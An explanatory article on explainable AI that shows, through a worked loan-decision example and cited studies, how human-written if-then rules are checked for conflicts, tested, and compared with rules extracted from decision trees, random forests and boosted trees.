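# Reconciling human-written rules with rules extracted from model explanations

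## The decision problem and a loan example

Reconciling human-written rules with rules extracted from a model is a problem in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the predictions of trained models intelligible to their users. The problem arises when a person and a model work on the same decisions. For instance, a loan officer has some if-then rules about whom to refuse, and the bank's model, trained on past applications, predicts "grant" or "refuse" for each new one. Algorithms can explain such a prediction with a rule too, meaning a set of conditions under which the model always predicts the same class. Since the officer's reasons and the model's reasons then have the same form, it is possible to compare them and act on the differences.

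The survey *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) calls any arrangement in which human and machine agents contribute jointly to the same task a hybrid decision-making system. Here the person contributes a human rule base, the usually incomplete set of rules that a person or an institution holds about the task. The model contributes a prediction on every case, and the person has to decide what to do with it. The person may accept the prediction. If it contradicts a rule that the person is sure of, it may be better to correct the model so that it follows the rule from then on. If the person has no rule for the case, the rule behind the model's prediction may be worth adding to the human rule base.

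Neither the rule base nor the model can simply replace the other, because a rule base with gaps leaves some applicants without an answer, and a model that answers every case still makes mistakes. In *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees, which are among the most accurate models for tabular data, on 13 public datasets. Accuracy on held-out cases ranged from 53.5% on a breast-tumour dataset to 97.3% on the bupa dataset. It was 69.3% on compas, where the task is to predict whether someone reoffends within two years.

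Overruling the model case by case does not correct it either. *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2023) describes a bank employee, Alice, whose software recommends against a loan for Bob, a client with a low income, a repaid loan and no debts. Alice has lent to such clients before, and she grants the loan, but the software will make the same recommendation for the next client with Bob's profile. Training a new model on data that includes Bob's case may not help, because many kinds of model can misclassify cases they were trained on.

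How much a person can contribute depends on the task, and it can be little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that simply combining human and AI judgments gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect choice between the two answers could not have gained more than 8.9 points. But those were judgments on single items. A rule applies to every case that fits its conditions, so it does more good or harm than a single judgment.

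### A tree, a rule and an applicant

*PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a credit model. PyXAI is a software library for explaining and correcting tree-based models. The credit model is hand-made, so it isn't evidence about real lending, but it is small enough to check every case on paper.

The model uses three features of a customer: annual income in thousands of dollars (I), whether they have already repaid a loan (R), and whether they have a permanent position (PP). An instance is one case to be decided, described by its feature values. The applicant in the example is the instance I = 25, R = 1, PP = 1, where 1 means yes for R and PP.

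The model is a decision tree. Each internal node tests a condition, the answer selects the branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the predicted class. This tree first tests whether I exceeds 30 and, if not, whether it exceeds 20. If I is 20 or below, the prediction is refuse. If I is above 20 but not above 30, the applicant gets the loan only with a permanent position. If I exceeds 30, an applicant who has repaid a loan gets the new one, and any other applicant needs a permanent position.

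For the applicant with an income of 25, the path runs through "not above 30", "above 20" and "permanent position" to a leaf that grants the loan. The bank employee disagrees, because their rule is to refuse anyone with an income of at most 30, regardless of job or history.

The PyXAI paper states the employee's rule for incomes lower than 30, while the library's documentation, CRIL's *Rectification for Decision Trees*, encodes it as I ≤ 30, the exact negation of the tree's condition I > 30. (CRIL is the French laboratory that develops the library.) The two versions differ only for an applicant with an income of exactly 30, but someone has to settle such points before a rule in everyday language can be compared with a model.

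### Coverage, silence and conflict

The employee's rule is a classification rule, an if-then statement whose body is a set of conditions and whose head is a class. Its body is I ≤ 30 and its head is refuse. A rule covers an instance that satisfies its body, so this one covers the applicant at 25. It does not cover an applicant at 40, so it neither refuses nor grants that person a loan. A rule base gives no decision for an instance that none of its rules covers.

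Every path through a decision tree is also a classification rule, with the tests along the path as its body and the leaf as its head. The credit tree has six leaves, so it gives six rules. Every possible applicant falls under exactly one of them.

| Applicants | Decision tree | Employee's rule |
|---|---|---|
| I ≤ 20 | refuse | refuse |
| 20 < I ≤ 30, no permanent position | refuse | refuse |
| 20 < I ≤ 30, permanent position | grant | refuse |
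| I > 30, loan repaid | grant | silent |
| I > 30, no loan repaid, permanent position | grant | silent |
| I > 30, no loan repaid, no permanent position | refuse | silent |

Three income bands, two values of R and two of PP make 12 kinds of applicant. The employee's rule covers eight of them. The tree gives the same answer on six of the eight and the opposite answer on the two with a permanent position and an income between 20 and 30. For the remaining four kinds, only the tree gives an answer. Even this toy case therefore contains all the situations that matter. The employee can accept the tree's refusal of an applicant with an income of 15, has a reason to correct the tree for the applicant at 25, and might learn a new rule from its answer for an applicant at 40 with a repaid loan.

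Two rules conflict when some possible instance satisfies both bodies and the heads give different classes. The tree's path for the applicant with an income of 25 has the body "I ≤ 30, I > 20, PP = 1". The condition I ≤ 30 is superfluous because the tree also grants the loan to everyone with a permanent position and a higher income. Removing it leaves the rule "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant". This rule conflicts with "if I ≤ 30, then refuse" because the applicant satisfies both bodies. Two rules can conflict even if each is right for some applicants.

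Whether two bodies can overlap depends on how their conditions are logically linked. Software for tree models typically treats each condition as a separate true-or-false variable, and the credit tree has four: I > 30, I > 20, R and PP. These have 16 combinations, but four of them make I > 30 true and I > 20 false, which is impossible for any income. This leaves the 12 kinds of applicant counted above. A domain theory records such links, and here it contains only one, that I > 30 implies I > 20.

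Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of their paper on distilling boosted trees, use the domain theory, Th, to define conflict exactly. Two rules with different heads and with bodies φ₁ and φ₂ conflict if and only if Th ∧ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is consistent, meaning that at least one assignment of true and false to the conditions makes all three parts true. For example, suppose one rule is "if I > 30 and R = 1, then grant" and the other is "if I ≤ 20, then refuse". Without the theory, a program would find an assignment that satisfies both bodies and would report a conflict. The theory excludes that assignment because I cannot be both above 30 and at most 20, so the rules do not conflict.

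A person's own rules can conflict too. In Coste-Marquis and Marquis's example, Alice has one rule to grant a loan if the customer has a low income but no debts, and another to refuse it if the customer has not repaid a previous loan. Each rule sounds sensible, but a customer who has a low income and no debts and has not repaid a previous loan falls under both, so Alice's expertise gives no usable answer.

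### Random forests and boosted trees

A single decision tree is easy to read but often not very accurate, so many practical models combine many trees. In a random forest, the trees vote, and the forest predicts the positive class if more than half of them do. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a three-tree forest that decides whether to grant a loan of $100,000 based on age, income and job status. One applicant is 33 and has an income of 52 and a permanent position. The first tree grants the loan because the applicant is over 25, not over 60, and earns more than 30. The second refuses because it grants loans only to people with a temporary position and an income above 50. The third grants the loan because the applicant has a permanent position and is over 25. The forest therefore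 grants the loan by two votes to one.

In boosted trees the leaves hold numbers instead of classes. The model adds the numbers from all its trees, and the sign of the total gives the class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) works through a model of two trees that classifies iris flowers. One flower scores −3 in one tree and −2 in the other, so its total is −5 and the model assigns it to the negative class. The total also measures confidence. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−S)) turns a total S into a probability for the positive class. A total of −5 gives about 0.0067, so the model is confident that the flower belongs to the negative class.

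The conference paper on distillation presents a boosted model of two trees alongside the credit tree described above, with income renamed salary. One of the two trees gives +1 to an applicant who earns more than 30 and has repaid a loan, and −1 to everybody else. The other gives −2 for an income up to 20 and +1 for an income between 20 and 30. Above 30, it gives +2 to applicants with a permanent position and −1 to those without. The applicant with an income of 25 therefore scores −1 + 1 = 0. In that paper, the total must exceed 0 for a loan to be granted, so the boosted model refuses the loan, which matches the employee's decision but not the credit tree's. Chagas and colleagues count a total of 0 as positive, so the same two trees would grant the loan under their convention.

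Under the stricter convention, adding up the scores for all 12 kinds of applicant shows that this boosted model grants a loan exactly when income exceeds 30 and the applicant has a permanent position. It never breaks the employee's rule, and it differs from the decision tree on three kinds of applicant. Two models for the same task can therefore differ in how far they agree with the same human rule, which is a good reason not to assume that a model's predictions will conflict with the rule or that they should override it.

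In a boosted tree model or a forest, a path through one tree ends in a vote or a number that the other trees can outweigh, so the path alone is not a classification rule for the whole model. The model cannot always be converted into a single readable tree first, because a decision tree equivalent to a boosted model needs exponentially more space in the worst case, according to the conference paper. Methods that extract a rule from such a model have to account for all the trees at once.

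### Oversight, deferral and learning together

People have designed several other ways to divide a decision between a person and a model, and the survey by Punzi and colleagues sorts them by how closely the two work together. The simplest is human oversight, in which the model predicts and the person either accepts the prediction or rejects it and decides alone. Its weak point is the overseer, because some people distrust a model too much once they have seen it fail, and others accept every prediction. The survey cites a pilot study in which legal experts working with a faulty system followed recommendations based on irrelevant or even random factors. An employee who checks each prediction against written rules at least has a standard that does not change with mood or trust in the software, but the check is only possible where the rules cover the case.

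Other systems learn when to abstain. In learning to reject, the model declines to predict when the expected loss from an error exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. Learning to defer also considers the person's track record, so that each case goes to whoever is more likely to get it right. This requires the person's predictions, as well as the true answers, for the training cases, which is expensive. It also addresses the narrower question of who should decide each case. A deferring system might send the applicant at 25 to the employee, who would refuse the loan, but the tree would still grant loans to similar applicants whenever it kept the case, and the employee would have learned nothing.

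Reconciling rules belongs to the category the survey calls learning together, in which the person and the model each show their reasoning and can each change in response. The category has loose boundaries, and *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on what "hybrid" covers. That paper describes a related approach, skeptical learning, in which a model learns alongside a human decision-maker and questions the human's decisions that seem doubtful given what it has learned. In explainable interactive learning, another related approach, the person corrects the model's explanation and the model then retrains on the correction.

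Punzi and colleagues find two weaknesses in learning-together systems that bear on rules. First, researchers have made little effort to measure how well a model complies with a person's corrections, or to prove anything about the effects of those corrections. Rules help here because logic can settle whether a tree obeys a rule, and rectification guarantees compliance by changing a classifier to obey given rules while keeping its other predictions. Second, current systems have no defence against incorrect human feedback. Guaranteed compliance makes this worse, if anything. If the bank employee had set the threshold at 30 by mistake, the corrected tree would refuse every applicant on the wrong side of it.

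## Writing and checking the human rule base

People usually take the rules for a human rule base from written guidelines, an institution's own policy or interviews with experts. Written sources already contain the rules, but people make mistakes when they turn a sentence into a body and a head. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, used a language model to translate 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, into formal rules. They kept only recommendations that named both a group of patients and an action. An expert in medicine and data science compared 565 of the resulting rules with the original text and found 80.1% correct. More than half of the incorrect rules left out context. For example, a recommendation from a chapter on type 2 diabetes could become a rule that did not mention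 diabetes and so covered far too many patients. Someone who copies rules out of a lending manual by hand can make the same mistake.

Policy documents also contain exceptions, which are easy to lose when translating clauses into rules. The pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) therefore stores each rule's scope, conditions and exceptions separately. It also rewords the source clause slightly to check whether the translation changes.

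Experts may rely on conditions that the data do not contain. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) recounts studies from 2001 and 2012 that compared a radiologist's rules for breast cancer with rules mined from patient data. One mined rule linked the density and volume of calcifications to malignancy. The radiologist thought this rule was risky without further evidence. The radiologist's own version also required an irregular shape, which the data alone could not confirm.

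### Using the model's conditions

A rule can be compared with a model only if both use the same conditions. One way to ensure this is to have the person write rules using the model's features, as in *Editable XAI* (2026), where the user and the AI share a list of attributes. Vague terms need definitions. Alice's "low income", for instance, has to become a number before software can apply it. If a condition has no counterpart in the data, dropping it makes the rule broader than the expert intended, so it is safer to collect the missing feature or exclude the rule from the comparison.

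Thresholds can differ even when the features match. Suppose the bank employee's limit were 28 instead of 30, while the credit tree tests only 20 and 30. Rounding up to 30 would refuse applicants between 28 and 30, whom the employee never meant to refuse. Rounding down to 20 does less harm because the rule covers no additional applicants, but it no longer covers those between 20 and 28. The exact solution is to add I > 28 as a fifth condition and extend the domain theory to state that I > 30 implies I > 28, and I > 28 implies I > 20.

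Software can write such a theory once it knows each feature's type, as PyXAI's documentation page *Theories* explains. It links the thresholds of a numerical feature and prevents a categorical feature from having two values at once. The list of a categorical feature's values may be incomplete. Audemard and colleagues, in their example of a forest for $100,000 loans, allow for job statuses other than the three in the data. Rules for unemployed, temporary and permanent applicants would then seem to cover everybody but would leave out a retired applicant.

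### Checking for contradictions

Now suppose the employee adds a second rule to the first:

- if I ≤ 30, then refuse
- if R = 1 and PP = 1, then grant

The rules' heads differ, and the domain theory allows a low earner to have both a repaid loan and a permanent position, so the rules conflict. The applicant with an income of 25 has both, so one rule refuses the loan and the other grants it. The same happens to an applicant with an income of 15 who has both. Of the 12 kinds of applicant, the refusal rule covers eight and the grant rule covers three, with two kinds covered by both. The rule base therefore gives a clear decision for seven kinds, conflicting decisions for two and no decision for three.

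A rule base contradicts itself on an instance only if two of the rules that cover it name different classes, so checking the rules in pairs is enough. Eight rules need at most 28 such checks. The check is simple when every condition limits a single feature and the theory links only conditions on the same feature. Two bodies then overlap unless some feature has no value that satisfies both. If the theory links different features, the check may need a solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true. Each body also needs its own check for conditions that cannot all hold, such as an income above 30 and at most 20.

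After correcting the translation errors by hand, Xie and Du used a solver to sort the conflicts in their guidelines. They found 37 pairs of rules with equivalent conditions and opposite advice, and 115 pairs in which one rule's conditions contained the other's. In the other 2,442 pairs, or 94% of the total, the conditions overlapped only partly. For example, one rule recommends the drug for patients with type 2 diabetes and reduced kidney function, while another rules it out for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. Both rules are sensible, but some patients meet the conditions of both. The employee's two rules conflict in the same way. The solver establishes only that such a patient is possible, so patient data are needed to find out which of the 2,442 conflicts matter often.

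Rules that remain in prose are harder to check. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes using a language model to find contradictions in written rules for AI models. When the researchers asked only for inconsistencies among related rules, 3 of 221 reports were valid. When they then required a concrete situation in which both rules apply and a reason why the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict, 5 of 13 reports were valid. A person checking rules by hand can adopt the same requirement and, for each alleged conflict, describe an applicant to whom both rules apply.

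### Repairing a contradiction

A concrete case also helps the person decide what the rules should have been. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents software for experts in law, ethics and psychology that describes a scenario in which their rules clash and suggests repairs. For the employee's two rules, there are at least four repairs:

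| Repair | Resulting rules | Applicant at 25 | Kinds decided, of 12 | Kinds on which the credit tree disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal takes priority | Refuse if I ≤ 30. Grant if I > 30, R = 1 and PP = 1. | refuse | 9 | 2 |
| Exception to the refusal | Refuse if I ≤ 30 and R = 0. Refuse if I ≤ 30 and PP = 0. Grant if R = 1 and PP = 1. | grant | 9 | 2 |
| Narrower bodies | Refuse if I ≤ 20. Grant if I > 20, R = 1 and PP = 1. | grant | 6 | 0 |
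| Overlap left open | Refuse if I ≤ 30 and R = 0. Refuse if I ≤ 30 and PP = 0. Grant if I > 30, R = 1 and PP = 1. | silent | 7 | 1 |

A rule's body is a list of conditions that must all hold, but "unless R and PP" means that at least one of R and PP fails, so the exception splits the refusal into two rules. The last repair suits an employee who does not know the answer for low earners with both characteristics. It has the same effect as leaving the contradiction in place during rectification, which keeps the model's prediction wherever the rules contradict each other.

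The narrower rule bodies agree with the credit tree on every case they decide, but partly because they adopt the tree's threshold of 20 and decide the fewest cases. An employee who had already seen the tree's predictions might choose this repair because it matches them, and the rules would then no longer be an independent check on the model. It is therefore better to settle contradictions before looking at the predictions.

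Programs can also set priorities automatically. Audemard and colleagues mine rules from data in order of support, the share of all instances that satisfy both the body and the head, and discard any rule that conflicts with one they have already kept. Discarding rules is reasonable when they are mined, because mined rules are plentiful. Applied to the employee's rules, the same method could delete the whole grant rule, including its undisputed answer for an applicant with an income of 40.

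### Reliability and coverage

Consistent rules can still be wrong, so the next step is to check them against cases with known answers. The usual measure is confidence, the share of the instances a rule covers that belong to the class it predicts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans with known outcomes, and 200 went to people with incomes of at most 30, of whom 120 defaulted. If refusing is the right answer for anyone who would default, the employee's original rule has a coverage of 20%, a confidence of 60% and a support of 12%. But a bank only learns the outcomes of loans it grants, so if it had always enforced the rule, it would have no cases to test the rule on.

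How much confidence a mined rule needs depends on what the rule is for. Audemard and colleagues accept only rules with 100% confidence, since they go on to treat them as true. CBA, an older system that builds classifiers out of mined rules, accepted rules with 50% confidence. Even 100% confidence is weak evidence on a small sample, since a rule with no exceptions in 30 randomly chosen cases could still have a true error rate of about 10%. Two rules with 100% confidence can never predict different outcomes for the same labelled case, but they may still do so for an applicant unlike any in the data.

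Recent evidence suggests that even careful people write rules with many errors and gaps. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied rules that label text automatically, including a set that sorts relations between chemicals and proteins into ten classes. The original rules in that set covered 86% of test cases and were right on 55% of those. The researchers revised them with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, which raised accuracy to 63% but lowered coverage to 81%. Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives the share of all test cases labeled correctly, which rose only from about 47% to 51%. These are hard text problems, and rules about a few loan features may well do better.

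Adding rules to fill gaps can create new contradictions. *GLEAN* (2026) reports on researchers' rules of thumb for judging whether statements about tables are true. The first set covered 11.9% of 1,000 examples without any conflicts and matched the correct answer half the time, no better than chance. A larger set covered 25.7% of a 300-example subset and matched the correct answer 70% of the time, but the conflict rate rose to 40%. The consistency check therefore needs repeating whenever the rule base grows.

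### Four rules against eight

Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025) report in *Augmenting Intelligence* that more rules are not always better. They predicted which customers would leave a company, using a churn dataset from AIX360, IBM's explainability toolkit. About 56% of the customers in the training data left. An algorithm found rules for customers likely to stay, and people supplied rules for customers likely to leave, such as a payment delay of more than 20 days. The researchers labelled each training case with a class and a code for the rule that explained it, then trained a classifier to predict both.

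| Configuration | Human rules | Class and explanation both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rules only | 0 | 75.15% |
| Hybrid | 3 | 90.05% |
| Manual expert system | 8 | 92.90% |
| Hybrid | 4 | 94.00% |

The hybrid of four rules beat the full expert system by 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose the four based on how many of the departing customers each of the eight rules covered and how much the rules overlapped. They measured overlap as the number of cases under both rules divided by the number under at least one, which averaged 0.09 for the chosen rules. The employee's two original rules have an overlap of 2/9, or 0.22, if each kind of applicant counts once. Those two rules contradict each other where they overlap, while overlapping rules with the same conclusion are only redundant.

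Krukrubo and colleagues attribute the surplus rules to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how common memorable events are. In their account, experts remember unusual departures and write complicated "anxiety rules" for them, while missing broader patterns that an algorithm finds easily. This is plausible, but they did not test it on any experts. A rule that covers few cases is not necessarily a mistake, because a model has the least data on rare cases.

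The margin over the expert system is weak evidence. The 94.00% score counts a case as correct only if both the class and the explanation are right. The set of possible explanations apparently changed with the rules, and four human explanations are easier to tell apart than eight. Judged on class alone, the four-rule hybrid was correct in about 95% of 2,000 cases, but there is no matching figure for the expert system. If the combined scores come from the same 2,000 cases, the margin is 22 customers, which could be chance. The claimed 50% saving in human effort is also doubtful, because someone had to write all eight rules before the researchers could pick four.

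The larger gain, from 75.15% to 90.05% with three rules, is too big to be chance, although a system without human rules may be bad at reproducing human explanations. These results come from one dataset in which customers often left. Krukrubo and colleagues note that in many real businesses fewer than 5% of customers leave. They suspect that the algorithm might then predict that everyone stays, so people would have to write nearly all the rules for departures. The study is a good reason to measure what each rule adds, but it does not establish that four rules, or half of an expert's rules, are enough elsewhere.

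### When an unreliable rule judges the model

Methods for correcting models usually assume that the person is reliable. In *Rectifying Classifiers*, Marquis (2022) explicitly assumes that the expert knows less than the whole task but is more reliable than the model. Rectification applies the expert's rule to every instance it covers (PyXAI documentation, *Rectification*), so a wrong rule overrides the model's correct predictions as well as its errors.

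Imposing a rule changes overall accuracy by c × (q − a), where c is the share of all cases the rule covers, q is the share of those cases the rule gets right, and a is the share of them the model gets right. In the example of 1,000 loans, the employee's rule has c = 0.20 and q = 0.60. If the model is right on 70% of the 200 loans the rule covers, imposing the rule reduces the number of correct predictions on them from 140 to 120, which lowers overall accuracy by two percentage points.

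A demonstration by CRIL shows how easily a doubtful rule can enter a rule base. It uses the compas data on reoffending and picks one person whom a decision tree misclassified as unlikely to reoffend. The tree predicted this because the person had no prior offences, had a score factor of 0, and was not under 25. The demonstration then supposes the user knows that everyone with these characteristics will reoffend, and it corrects the tree to match. The example is only meant to show how the correction command works, but one misclassified person is no evidence for a rule about everyone similar, and the command does not test the rule on the data before applying it.

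An unreliable rule does harm even if nobody changes the model. It leads people to reject correct predictions, and it can keep a correct extracted rule out of the human rule base because the two conflict. One safeguard is to estimate a rule's effect before adopting it. RuleEdit, a system by Lee and Teo, shows users the projected change in performance before they commit to a new threshold. The estimate should compare the rule with the model on the cases the rule covers. A model with 90% accuracy overall may be right on only half of those cases, and a rule with 60% confidence would then improve it.

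## Extracting a rule from a model's prediction

Once the person's rules are consistent and tested, they can be compared with the model's rules. A model does not come with a list of rules, so a program has to extract one from each prediction. The extracted rule is faithful if the model predicts the rule's class on every instance the rule covers. An unfaithful rule has counterexamples. In their paper on PyXAI, Audemard and colleagues describe these as pairs of instances that share an explanation but get different predictions. Marques-Silva (2022) mentions an explanation that fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. An employee who disagreed with such a rule could not tell whether they disagreed with the model.

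Some extraction programs read the model's internals, such as the thresholds in its trees, and can prove that a rule is faithful. Others only query the model, submitting cases and recording the predictions. These work with any model, but they usually have to estimate how often a rule holds.

### Decision trees

The simplest rule to extract from a decision tree is the path to the leaf. The conditions on that path form the direct reason for the prediction. For the applicant at 25, the direct reason is "I ≤ 30, I > 20, PP = 1". It is faithful, but the condition I ≤ 30 is unnecessary, as shown earlier.

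An abductive explanation is any set of an instance's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is an abductive explanation that loses this guarantee if any one of its values is dropped. To find one, a program can start with all the instance's feature values and try dropping each in turn. If the remaining values still guarantee the prediction, the program leaves that value out, and otherwise it puts it back. One pass is enough, because dropping more values later cannot make a needed value unnecessary.

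*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a fast test for whether the guarantee still holds. The remaining conditions guarantee "grant" if every path to a "refuse" leaf contains at least one test that contradicts them. The credit tree has three such paths:

- I ≤ 30 and I ≤ 20
- I ≤ 30, I > 20 and PP = 0
- I > 30, R = 0 and PP = 0

For the applicant at 25, the pass goes as follows.

| Condition tried | Conditions that would remain | Open path to "refuse" | Result |
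|---|---|---|---|
| I ≤ 30 | I > 20, R = 1, PP = 1 | none | drop |
| I > 20 | R = 1, PP = 1 | I ≤ 20 | keep |
| R = 1 | I > 20, PP = 1 | none | drop |
| PP = 1 | I > 20 | both paths with PP = 0 | keep |

The extracted rule is "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant". Trying the conditions in another order gives the same rule, because this applicant has only one sufficient reason.

Paths in decision trees often contain superfluous conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) reports a path of five conditions that can be shortened to two, and finds redundancy even in trees that an algorithm had optimised to be small. For some functions, redundancy is unavoidable even in the smallest possible tree. A bank that chose a decision tree because people can read it would therefore still benefit from shortening the paths before comparing them with human-written rules.

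The pass does not necessarily find the shortest reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) recalls a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a shortest one, even for a single tree, unless P = NP. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P = NP is the widely doubted hypothesis that a large class of apparently hard search problems has algorithms of this kind.)

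### Several reasons for one prediction

An applicant with an income of 40, a permanent position and no repaid loan also gets the loan, but has two sufficient reasons:

- I > 20 and PP = 1
- I > 30 and PP = 1

Which rule the program finds depends on the order in which it tries to drop conditions. If it tries I > 30 first, it drops that condition and keeps I > 20. If it tries I > 20 first, it drops that and keeps I > 30. A program that starts from the direct reason instead of the full list can only find "I > 30 and PP = 1", because this applicant's path never tests whether income exceeds 20.

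Both rules are faithful, but the rule with threshold 20 covers four of the 12 kinds of applicant and the rule with threshold 30 covers two. Only the broader rule conflicts with the employee's refusal of everyone with an income of at most 30. The choice of explanation therefore affects whether a conflict appears, and a program's default order can determine that choice without anyone noticing. The broader rule is the better default here because it reveals more of what the tree does, and the domain theory makes the narrower rule a special case of it.

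With many features, a prediction can have more reasons than anyone could read. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a decision tree's classification of one image of a handwritten digit, and some of them had little in common. Two reasons for the same prediction may even share no conditions. *ExplAIner* (2026), a paper on a query language for explaining classifiers, constructs trees in which an instance has exactly two irredundant explanations, each using features that the other leaves out.

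One remedy is to summarise the reasons. For a decision tree, a program can find in polynomial time which conditions appear in every sufficient reason, in at least one, and in none. For the applicant at 40, PP = 1 appears in both reasons, each income condition appears in one, and R = 0 appears in neither. The employee then knows that the tree's decision depends on the permanent position, whichever rule the program returns.

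Another remedy is to let the user choose. PyXAI can exclude conditions the user finds unintelligible, or prefer some features to others. In lecture slides from April 2026, Audemard and colleagues note that preferences drastically reduce the number of candidate reasons for a forest's predictions. For a comparison with a human rule base, the natural choice is to prefer the features that the person's rules use, but this can make the model look more like the person than it is, because the program may leave out equally valid reasons that the person has never considered.

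### Random forests

In a random forest, the direct reason combines the paths of all the trees that voted for the winning class. For the 33-year-old who applied for a $100,000 loan, the paths of the two trees that voted to grant it combine into "age over 25, age at most 60, income over 30, permanent position".

Shortening a rule extracted from a random forest is harder than for a single tree, because the trees can vote differently on each case. A program must check that, with the rule's conditions fixed, no combination of the remaining features produces a majority for the other class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, prove that this check is coNP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. A forest can represent any formula made of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D", so a fast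 check would also quickly determine whether such a formula is always true, a problem known to be hard.

The same paper introduced majoritary reasons to avoid this difficulty. A majoritary reason is a set of the instance's conditions that forces the predicted class in more than half of the trees, where every condition in the set is needed to do so. The program again tries to drop one condition at a time, but it tests each tree separately and counts how many are certain to vote for the predicted class. Testing a tree takes time proportional to its size, so a full pass over n conditions takes on the order of n × |F| steps, where |F| is the total size of the forest.

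For the applicant aged 33, one majoritary reason is "age over 25, income over 30, permanent position". The third tree grants the loan to anyone over 25 with a permanent position. The first tree also grants it to these people if they are over 60 or have an income over 30. Both trees therefore vote for the loan whenever these three conditions hold, so the second tree's vote cannot change the outcome.

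Every majoritary reason is faithful, because it guarantees the votes of a majority of trees, which decide the forest's prediction. But it can contain conditions that aren't needed to guarantee that prediction. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with a forest of three trees that identifies Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which the plant spreads sideways through new shoots. A table in their 2026 slides shows that the forest classifies any fragrant, sympodial plant as a Cattleya, whatever its other two features.

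| One or two leaves | Large flowers | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If a plant is fragrant and sympodial, tree 2 always votes yes, and trees 1 and 3 can each vote no but never for the same plant. A majority therefore always votes yes, which makes "fragrant and sympodial" a sufficient reason. It is not a majoritary reason, because only tree 2 is certain to vote yes. For a plant with all four features, every majoritary reason has three conditions, so each gives a narrower rule than is needed to guarantee the forest's prediction.

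In theory, the surplus can be arbitrarily large. In the 2021 experiments, however, Audemard and colleagues found that majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than sufficient ones, partly because they tried 50 random orders for each majoritary reason and kept the shortest result, but computed only one sufficient reason per instance. The comparison still shows that a fast method, repeated a few dozen times, can produce reasons as short as those from a slower one. The program can also start from a majoritary reason and use a solver to remove any remaining surplus.

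Recent tests suggest that the hard problem is often manageable in practice. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) compares PyXAI with its own method, which uses a general-purpose solver to search for explanations that satisfy a list of logical requirements. The tests used 20 datasets with 100 test instances each, models of 100 trees with a depth of at most 6, and a limit of 100 seconds per instance.

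| Task | Model | PyXAI finished | Solver method finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | random forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majoritary reason | random forest | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majoritary reasons | random forest | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific reason | boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

PyXAI always found a sufficient reason in time, despite the worst-case results. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is much harder. In the 2021 experiments, a limit of 600 seconds was enough for only 10 instances, all from the compas data.

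Length is a more serious obstacle for whoever has to read the rule. When Takemura and colleagues' method could list all the majoritary reasons, those reasons averaged 13.9 conditions on COMPAS and 82.6 on a German credit dataset. The shortest reason for each case may be much shorter, and conditions on the same feature can be merged into an interval. Audemard and colleagues used a student job placement dataset in which 13 features had become about 230 conditions, so merging would reduce even a very long rule to at most 13 intervals. But a loan officer's own rules may have two or three conditions, and a faithful rule with 13 is still hard to compare with them.

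The domain theory can shorten rules, because an income above 50 makes a separate test for an income above 30 unnecessary. But once conditions are linked, finding a short abductive explanation becomes hard even for a single tree, as Audemard and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on association rules. They keep the computation fast by using only unit propagation, which repeatedly fills in values that follow directly from those already known. Unit propagation can miss some consequences, in which case the rule is longer than necessary but still faithful. They shorten explanations further by adding rules mined from the data to the domain theory.

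### Boosted trees

In boosted trees, guaranteeing the votes of a majority of trees is not enough, because one tree's large number can outweigh many small ones. *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced tree-specific reasons, which use the lowest and highest number that each tree can still contribute once certain conditions are fixed. To explain a positive prediction, the program adds up the lowest numbers, and the conditions are enough if the total exceeds 0. For a negative prediction, it adds up the highest numbers, and the total must be at most 0. It again drops conditions one at a time as long as the total still meets the requirement. According to CRIL's documentation, finding the lowest and highest numbers takes linear time.

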